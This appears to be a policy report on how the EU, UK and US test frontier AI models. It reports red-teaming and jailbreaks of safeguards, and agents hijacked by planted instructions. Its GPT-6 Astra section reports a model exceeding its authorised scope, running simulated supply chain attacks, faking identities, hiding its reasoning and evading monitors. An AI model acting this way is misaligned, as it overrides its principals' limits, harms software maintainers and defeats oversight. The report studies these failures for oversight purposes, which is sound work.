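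A developer could provide the tokens free of charge, but the evaluators would then depend on the developer for the size of their tests as well as for the model.

Evaluators who test a model's weights on their own computers need enough memory to hold them. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, take up 1,000 gigabytes, so holding them requires six AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Evaluators might also want to retrain the whole model to find out whether further training removes its safeguards. Standard methods need about 16 bytes per parameter for this, or roughly 84 of the same chips. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need fewer chips, and an attacker would probably use one of those first.

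The EU's public supercomputers could provide the chips, but researchers from many institutions share these machines. The Commission would have to separate its work from theirs before a developer could reasonably entrust it with unreleased weights.

### Secure premises and cleared personnel

An evaluation body needs good security because it holds material that criminals and foreign governments want. Besides model weights, its files may contain working attack code, details of unpatched software flaws, and a model's answers to questions about pathogens. If it can't protect this material, its tests create a new security risk, and developers have a good reason to refuse it deep access to their models.

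For protection, an evaluation body first needs computers disconnected from ordinary office networks and strict limits on who can enter the room or copy a file. It also needs monitoring that staff can't switch off, outside experts who try to break in, and a plan for stopping an agent that reaches a real system. In its 2026 notice, the European Commission seeks specialists in protecting model weights and in confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it.

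Some staff need security clearance, a government background check that allows a person to read classified information. Without it, they can't learn from intelligence agencies which methods attackers already use, and they may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct, because the correct answer is secret. The notice requires character references but does not list clearance as a condition for applying, though the Commission could still ask for it for particular posts. National authorities check EU staff, and this can add months to a hiring procedure that already loses candidates.

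### Early and deep access

Even a good test may be useless for deciding whether to release a model if the evaluation body gets access late. ENISA, for example, got Mythos 5 only after Anthropic had produced a newer version. That was too late to influence the original release, though ENISA could still find weaknesses.

European access to a model can also depend on the US government. According to ECO, Anthropic withdrew its new Claude Fable model in June 2026 after the White House barred the company from giving foreign citizens access, and restored it at the end of the month. A European evaluation body would have lost access too, even with a signed agreement and a team ready to start.

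Even complete access to a model does not show why its developer made particular decisions. Suppose one company stops looking for jailbreaks because its launch date has arrived, and another stops after skilled testers have spent four weeks without finding any. Both can truthfully report that they found none. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

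The Commission can already ask for much of this under Article 91. A common taxonomy would make the answers easier to compare, though companies might learn to give the expected answer in each category. Evaluators who watched the decisions as they were made would be harder to mislead. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Most of these laboratories are outside the EU, so the plan would probably need the consent of the companies and perhaps of their governments.

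### Legal authority

A body without legal authority can test only what developers choose to share, and it can't make them fix the problems it finds. AISI and CAISI are in this position, whereas the Commission has binding powers.

Using those powers takes experience. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act. That team could draw on years of competition cases and opened its first proceedings against a large platform within months. The AI Office has fewer people and a more technical subject, and Christoph thinks even fewer outside evaluators are qualified to test frontier models.

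Legal authority can also make developers more guarded. An engineer may tell AISI about a worrying result because AISI can't fine her employer, but she might ask a lawyer before telling the Commission, which can. The EU could reduce this problem by protecting companies that report a fault promptly, but it would have to avoid excusing negligence.

### Stable funding

Tests for frontier models go out of date quickly. Once the best models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and evaluators need a harder one. A body with funding for only one year can buy tests but may be unable to replace them, and its staff will start looking for other jobs before the money runs out.

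The AI Office began without new funds. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission expected to need about 100 people, 80 from outside and 20 from its own departments, but did not expect extra financing in the EU's 2021 to 2027 budget. The Commission planned to fund the Omnibus posts with money redirected from its digital technology programme, including funds meant for AI.

The 40 posts advertised for 2027 are uncertain for the same reason. They depend on the annual budget and on negotiations over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. A multi-year budget line would let the Office offer longer contracts and order computing power in advance, but Parliament and the member states would have to give up some yearly control over the money.

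### Independence from developers

Evaluators can depend on developers for access, money or jobs. Each of these ties gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient, though none proves that the evaluator is biased.

Access matters most for units without legal powers. Suppose an institute gets a new model three weeks before release and publishes a critical report. If the developer offers only three days next time, the institute may write a milder report to get its three weeks back. The public would probably never find out. Institutes can make such pressure visible by publishing, after each test, what access they requested and what they received. The Commission depends less on developers' goodwill because it can issue a binding decision, but it still faces some of this pressure because it prefers dialogue.

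The main concern with testing companies is that developers choose and pay them. Instead, all developers could pay into a fund that a public authority would use to hire evaluators. Developers would still pay for testing but could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. The Commission's Omnibus proposal contained a similar idea for some high-risk AI systems. Providers would have paid the fees, and the Commission could have had a notified body do the assessment while remaining responsible for it.

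Employment ties are the hardest to deal with, because the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them. CFG, a think tank, notes that one key performance indicator for the British and American institutes was hiring staff with experience at frontier companies. Geoffrey Irving came to AISI from DeepMind, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Wout Schellaert, who tested models for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023, joined the AI Office in early 2025 and has since left.

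An engineer who joins from a developer may still own shares in it. If she holds €500,000 worth, she could lose money if a finding delays the developer's release and gain money from a finding against a competitor. She could sell the shares or avoid testing either company's models, but in a unit with only one or two cyber specialists, the second option may leave nobody to run the test.

An evaluator's next job can create as serious a conflict of interest as their last one. Evaluators on one-year contracts have to think early about where to work next, and AI developers are the obvious employers. For two years after leaving, former EU officials must notify their institution of a new job, and it can forbid the job or set conditions if there is a conflict. According to the recruitment notice, conflict-of-interest rules apply to the new posts. Stricter waiting periods would protect the tests but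 make short contracts even less attractive, so the Commission would probably have to offer longer contracts or pay people while they wait.

The European Commission is considering both waiting periods and rotation for evaluators who work inside a company for months. Rotation makes evaluators less likely to come to see the company's staff as colleagues. But it also removes people once they understand how the company works, so a team could replace one member at a time.

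### Three ways to organise the work

The EU could test models inside the AI Office, contract the work out, or set up a separate institute.

Voss and Pour Demain both favour a larger regulator; Voss calls for 200 staff and Pour Demain for 160. Evaluators inside the Office can see confidential files, start as soon as the Commission gets access, and explain their results directly to the Office's lawyers. They can also use what they learn from one model when they evaluate the next. But the Office would have to hire them under the rules that have held it back so far. A developer could also object that the same institution designed the test, ran it and then imposed the fine. The Commission could answer part of that objection by having outside scientists review the method before it brings a case, and the developer can go to court.

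The Commission is contracting out evaluation work through its €9 million tender. Contractors can pay market salaries, hire people of any nationality and add staff when several models appear at once. At the Omnibus rate of €110,000 a year, €9 million would pay for about 82 person-years of work. Consultancies charge more, and at twice the rate the money would employ 22 evaluators for less than two years, with nothing left for computing. Contractors may also work for the companies they assess, and they take their experience with them when the contract ends. The Office needs its own experts to notice if a contractor's work is poor.

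The Commission has promised new evaluation capacity for 2027 but has not settled its form, which could be a separate European institute. ECO names AISI as a leading example of such a body. An institute with its own statute could set higher salaries, recruit outside the EU and publish results without waiting for an enforcement decision. Developers might also share more with scientists who do not impose fines. The Commission wants the new capacity to draw on evaluation expertise emerging in the member states, and an institute with several national partners could do this well.

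Such an institute could not demand access to a model on its own authority, because Article 92 gives that power to the Commission. It would need either an agreement with the developer or an appointment as an independent expert. If its findings could lead to a fine, developers might be as cautious with it as they are with the Office. It would also compete with the Office for the same few specialists, and if it paid more, it could weaken the regulator it was meant to support.

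It seems most practical for contractors or an institute to do most of the routine testing and for a core team in the Office to repeat the tests behind important results. With two specialists for each of the four risks, one could step aside if they had a conflict of interest. Adding perhaps six engineers would bring the core team to 14 people. The safety unit may already have enough technical staff for that, if it can keep them and fill any gaps in expertise, but it does not have enough to test every release itself.

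## What the UK's AI Security Institute has found and changed

The European Commission has not announced a model evaluation under the AI Act, so evidence on whether government testing works has to come from units that started earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. To judge its record, it helps to ask whether it found something the developer had missed, whether anyone acted on the finding, and whether that action reduced harm.

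A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next, because a developer can ignore a serious flaw or quickly fix one that no attacker would have used.

| Question | Good evidence | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the unit find something new? | A dated report of a flaw, and the developer's admission that it did not know about it | A striking result on a test the developer had already run |
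| Did anyone act on it? | A change to the model, its safeguards or its release that the developer links to the report | A change the developer was already planning |
| Did harm fall? | Fewer successful attacks than in a similar group without the change | The developer's statement that its product is now safer |

If a developer finds that its model can break into a company network and AISI reports the same result a month later, AISI has discovered nothing new, but the government no longer has to rely on the developer's claim.

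The question about harm is the hardest to answer because nobody records prevented attacks. Researchers usually measure something related instead, such as how long skilled testers need to get past a safeguard. If that time rises, fewer people will probably succeed, but the number of attacks prevented remains unknown.

### Access without a legal power

The British government created the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, developers agreed to submit new models for testing, and in February 2024 the institute announced that it had begun testing models before release.

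By May, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were worried that some developers were not keeping to the agreement. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, they asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report the developer's reasons.

In late 2024, AISI published pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it ran with its American counterpart, according to AISI's list of publications. It has since made agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

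All these arrangements are voluntary. In January 2025 the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, as reported in Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so the promise did not clearly include a right to demand models. When an MP asked six months later whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). AISI still had no legal right to models in November 2026.

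AISI's access to models also depends on the US government. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a few organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The United States then restricted some models. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in July, in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, that Britain might not be able to rely on its allies for critical technologies.

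On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The company had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

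AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the letter.

The loss of access was short. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reports that the White House reversed its ban after lobbying by Narayan. He did not list all the models, so AISI may not have received every one it had missed. He acknowledges in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be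 "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI can test open-weight models without permission because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. But if it waits for the public release, it gets the model at the same time as any attacker.

### How long a safeguard holds

AISI's most direct evidence on the misuse of hosted models comes from attacking their safeguards. AISI reported that by December 2025 its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. They also compared how much expert time it took to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart.

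The later model held out about 40 times as long as the earlier one, for several hours rather than minutes, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

A safeguard that takes experts a few hours to break will not stop a determined group with the right skills, but it will stop many people who would otherwise have copied a trick from the internet, provided nobody publishes the method for breaking it.

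The result is weaker evidence of AISI's own influence, because the companies it helps to strengthen safeguards also employ their own testers and hire others. The comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, and the government acknowledges that protection varies between companies. The comparison also depends on the testers, who would have attacked the later model more efficiently if they had learned useful tricks from the earlier one. In that case, the 40-fold figure would understate the improvement.

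Expert hours may also become a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. The automated technique that AISI published in February 2026 finds universal jailbreaks with little human effort once someone has written the software. An attacker with that software may need only some computing time to break a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours.

### The flaws OpenAI fixed

AISI's joint work with CAISI, the American unit, is a more detailed example of what happens after a government tester reports a flaw. From May to August 2025, AISI tried to get past the biological misuse protections in two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

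OpenAI gave AISI far more access than a customer gets, including prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could examine the others separately, and suspended the system that bans suspicious accounts.

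The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned configuration errors that let a user get harmful material into or out of the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies. It also further trained its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests.

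Meanwhile, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws. They could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of CAISI reporting them. OpenAI doesn't give repair times for the flaws AISI found.

This work meets the first two tests well. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate flaws in its own products, and it links specific fixes to specific reports.

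The evidence on harm is strongest for the two flaws CAISI found. They were in a product that people were already using, and CAISI had built an attack that worked about half the time. Fixing them therefore removed a real danger, though criminals might never have found the same combination. An independent retest would show whether the fix was complete.

The evidence on harm is less direct for biological misuse. OpenAI reports that, in AISI's view, the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which in normal service would probably get the user banned before the attack was ready.

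AISI's access also let it find some failures that an outsider would have struggled to find. Fixing these prevents less immediate harm than fixing an error that any user could find by accident, but it offers some protection if the design of the safeguards later leaks. AISI's share of the overall improvement is impossible to calculate, because OpenAI also used more than 5,000 hours of testing from three other campaigns.

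OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August while the work continued. The company reports changes to the safeguards but no delay to either release.

NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the joint work led to concrete security improvements at Anthropic and OpenAI, and refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

### The GPT-6 Astra report

AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra and the developer's own tests suggested opposite conclusions. AISI tested the model before its release on 3 September 2026 and published its findings on 28 September. It asked the model to carry out a security test within a defined scope and checked whether it attacked software outside that scope. The test ran in a simulation, so no live system was at risk, and the classifiers that normally block hacking were off.

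In a supply chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and none for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects, and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

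If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Astra's higher rate is then unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least that large about 0.6% of the time if the runs were independent.

When AISI repeated the test with instructions that limited it to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions do not fully explain the attacks either. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

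The main weakness of the test is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. AISI concludes only that it is "possible" the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI also reported that Sol went beyond an authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

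Both sets of results may be accurate, because a model can respect its limits in ordinary programming work and break them during a long hacking task. AISI had also used information from earlier incidents to design its test. The conflicting results are good evidence that AISI found a problem OpenAI's own tests had missed.

It is harder to show that the finding changed anything. OpenAI knew about the behaviour when it released the model. Socket points out that the system card described independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply chain attacks and created fake identities, but the launch announcement didn't mention these evaluations. They were almost certainly AISI's, since the behaviour matches what AISI found.

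OpenAI released Astra with classifiers against hacking and a system that monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. AISI thinks such monitoring may be necessary, but OpenAI describes it as an extension of its internal system and does not credit AISI. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. The change log does not link this caution to AISI's result.

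The monitoring may not be a reliable substitute for better behaviour. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra also sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to.

### Warnings to government and business

AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to help developers strengthen their systems and to give governments a better understanding of the risks.

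The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on two years of tests. It found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In May 2026 AISI reported that progress in its narrow cyber tests had sped up.

A government unit can make comparisons that no single developer can, because several companies show it their models. Soon after AISI tested Mythos Preview, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on the institute's expert-level cyber tasks (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*), so the danger was not confined to one company's restricted model.

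AISI also found that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The short gap limits how much harm better safeguards can prevent. Even if a company made its hosted model impossible to misuse, attackers might get similar abilities within half a year from an open-weight model whose safeguards they can remove.

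The government can act on such warnings quickly. On 15 April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, ministers told business leaders in a letter that cyber threats were changing and that companies had to respond differently. Their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) cites AISI's test of the model as evidence.

A harder test led to more specific advice. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

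AISI ran the test with the safeguards switched off and no human defenders trying to stop the attack. A router error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations not to treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended company.

The NCSC nevertheless told organisations to reassess their risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the agency's advice, which includes fixing vulnerabilities within hours and taking systems off the internet if they do not need to be there. AISI's result gave the NCSC a reason to insist on urgency, but the NCSC acknowledged that none of the advice was new.

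OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report from TRT Haber. The company said the public version, which came out about two weeks before AISI published its findings, has stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking, and that customers must pass extra security checks to get wider access. OpenAI did not say that it had added these restrictions because of the test.

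On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs parts of a letter in which AISI warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. AISI called this judgement highly uncertain, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. Burnham announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement on AI safety, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

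AISI's letter clearly influenced how Burnham made his case. Its effect on the decisions is less certain, because he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and a cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions.

None of this shows that businesses are safer. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. The warnings may still have helped, since attackers had better tools by then and alert organisations may report more attacks. To test this, the NCSC could compare how many attacks succeeded against organisations that followed its advice and against similar ones that did not.

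### What outsiders have confirmed

AISI's review of 2025 lists ten achievements and describes the institute's work as rigorous science turned into practical action. Others support several of the review's claims, but most of these supporters took part in the work.

| Claim | Who makes it | Who else supports it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested | AISI | OpenAI, for its own safeguards |
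| OpenAI fixed flaws after reports from AISI and CAISI | OpenAI | AISI and NIST, which both have a stake in the joint work |
| GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its scope | AISI | OpenAI, whose system card describes such attacks |
| Two models took control of a well-defended simulated network | AISI | The NCSC, which helped review the network's security design |

Academics would struggle to repeat these tests because AISI often uses unreleased versions or models with their safeguards switched off. Outside scientists can check some of its other research, such as its experiments on persuasion, which *Science* published. Publication supports the quality of the research but does not show whether AISI changes what developers do.

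Parliament has looked mainly at AISI's powers. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which identifies ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a legal right to access models or any power to halt unsafe development or deployment. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the MPs heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

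The committee wants a separate regulator that could demand independent checks, pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a release. AISI would supply technical evidence but take no part in enforcement.

The government has not ruled out legislation. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, criticises the announcement for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Her criticism of the government also applies to AISI's position, because AISI still has no way to stop a release if a developer disagrees with it.

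In his September letter, de Zoete defended voluntary cooperation by arguing that AISI's "trusted relationships" give it access to the models that matter most. He is partly right, because a developer that feared a fine might not have shared the reasoning of its internal monitors or met testers every week. But AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 despite the trust between it and Anthropic, and a British law might not have secured access either if the White House had objected.

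Another concern is that AISI may publish selectively. It published its Astra findings 25 days after the model's release, and the public cannot read the dozen or more vulnerability reports it sent to OpenAI. Secrecy is reasonable while a flaw remains unfixed, but it prevents the public from knowing whether AISI has withheld other findings that would embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs. AISI has at least published unfavourable results about its partners, and in the summer of 2026 it disclosed that its own controls had failed in tests with live internet access. It could be more open by listing every model it has tested and when it reported its findings.

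The institute has sometimes been slow to respond to Parliament. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request to meet AISI had still not been confirmed after almost two months.

Critics also worry that the institute's remit has become too narrow. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told MPs in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Discrimination by a recruitment tool would not obviously fit this description, although it may affect far more people than biological attacks do.

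AISI's research has remained broader than its name suggests. Since the change, it has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, whether models flatter their users, and how much AI raises productivity at work. These studies are not regular testing for unfair treatment, and a government that wanted such testing would have to assign it to someone.

The committees have examined AISI's access and legal powers, but they have not measured its effect on harm. An auditor could sample AISI's private reports and check when the developer first knew of each flaw, what the developer changed, and whether the repair withstood a new attack. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, could inspect AISI's files but would need the developers' cooperation to see theirs.

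## What the United States and joint international testing add to the evidence

The American evaluation unit, CAISI, also depends on developers' consent, but its position has been much less stable than AISI's. It has tested many American models before release but has published little about them. Its most detailed public reports cover Chinese models.

### How CAISI's mandate changed

The Biden administration created the unit as the US AI Safety Institute, within the standards agency NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. Under President Trump, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its emphasis. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists its tasks, which include comparing American AI with that of "adversaries", tracking the use of foreign models, and looking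 for security flaws and foreign influence in them. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact for testing, so it works with American developers while assessing their foreign competitors.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its two older agreements to fit its new mandate. The agreements cover tests before and after release, including in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

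A month later, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. They also told CAISI to take down the announcement of the May agreements, but testing continued internally.

After the halt, CAISI still published a joint evaluation with AISI and worked with Scale AI on the DualChem benchmark. But on 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. It had lost two directors since April, the first within days of his appointment, and the head of NIST was filling in as director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report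 informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring more attention and money to CAISI, which has a budget of $10 million a year.

### Testing before release is still voluntary

As of early December 2026, no federal rule requires a developer to submit a model for testing before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary scheme and rules out mandatory licensing. The government would get access to the most capable models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

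The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", so the government could see it well before the public does. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the scheme, and NIST is only consulted, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). A classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models qualify, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether the government has left out a model it should have examined. The White House finalised the scheme in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

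On 29 September six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under deadlines agreed on 3 December, each company will hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies choose the auditors, so the accord doesn't replace government testing. In the Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role that leaves for government evaluators.

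The rules may change again soon. A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has until about 1 February 2027 to recommend how to oversee AI. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force is considering mandatory incident reports, through which the government would learn of failures after they happen.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

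In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In the security tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

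NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), which covers a later model, describes its methods in more detail and gives the share of tasks that each model solved on nine benchmarks.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (developed by CAISI) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
| Software | PortBench (developed by CAISI, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
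| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To combine these scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the models are the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

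p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises with ability. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

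CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the gap was about two months.

### Did the choice of tests favour American models?

Lutnick presented the 2025 evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which invites suspicion. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, a personal essay, Hartford calls the evaluation a "hit piece" and argues that its purpose is control. He points out that CAISI found no malicious code, back doors or data theft in the models. That is a fair objection to treating them as spyware, but it doesn't answer the hijacking result, which concerns how easily an outside attacker can misuse an agent.

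A more technical objection is that the measured lag depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight and divides a field's weight equally among its benchmarks. Of the nine benchmarks in the table, the three on which V4 Pro did worst therefore carry half the total weight, and CAISI developed two of those three. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics benchmarks, so a test suite with more science and mathematics would probably have shown a shorter lag.

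CAISI has reasonable replies. It committed to its overall benchmark suite in advance, so it could not drop tests on which the Chinese model did well. Its non-public benchmarks are harder to train for than the public ones that DeepSeek reported. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in its set-up. The mathematics benchmarks barely distinguish the models, since all three scored above 90%.

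Committing in advance prevents CAISI from selecting fields after seeing the results, but it could still have chosen fields in which it expected American models to lead. Some of its results count against a simple trade motive. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. NIST also published mixed results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. That model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models but seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

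The objection applies less to the evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that CAISI ran the evaluation jointly with AISI and used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. On 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice. The strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average.

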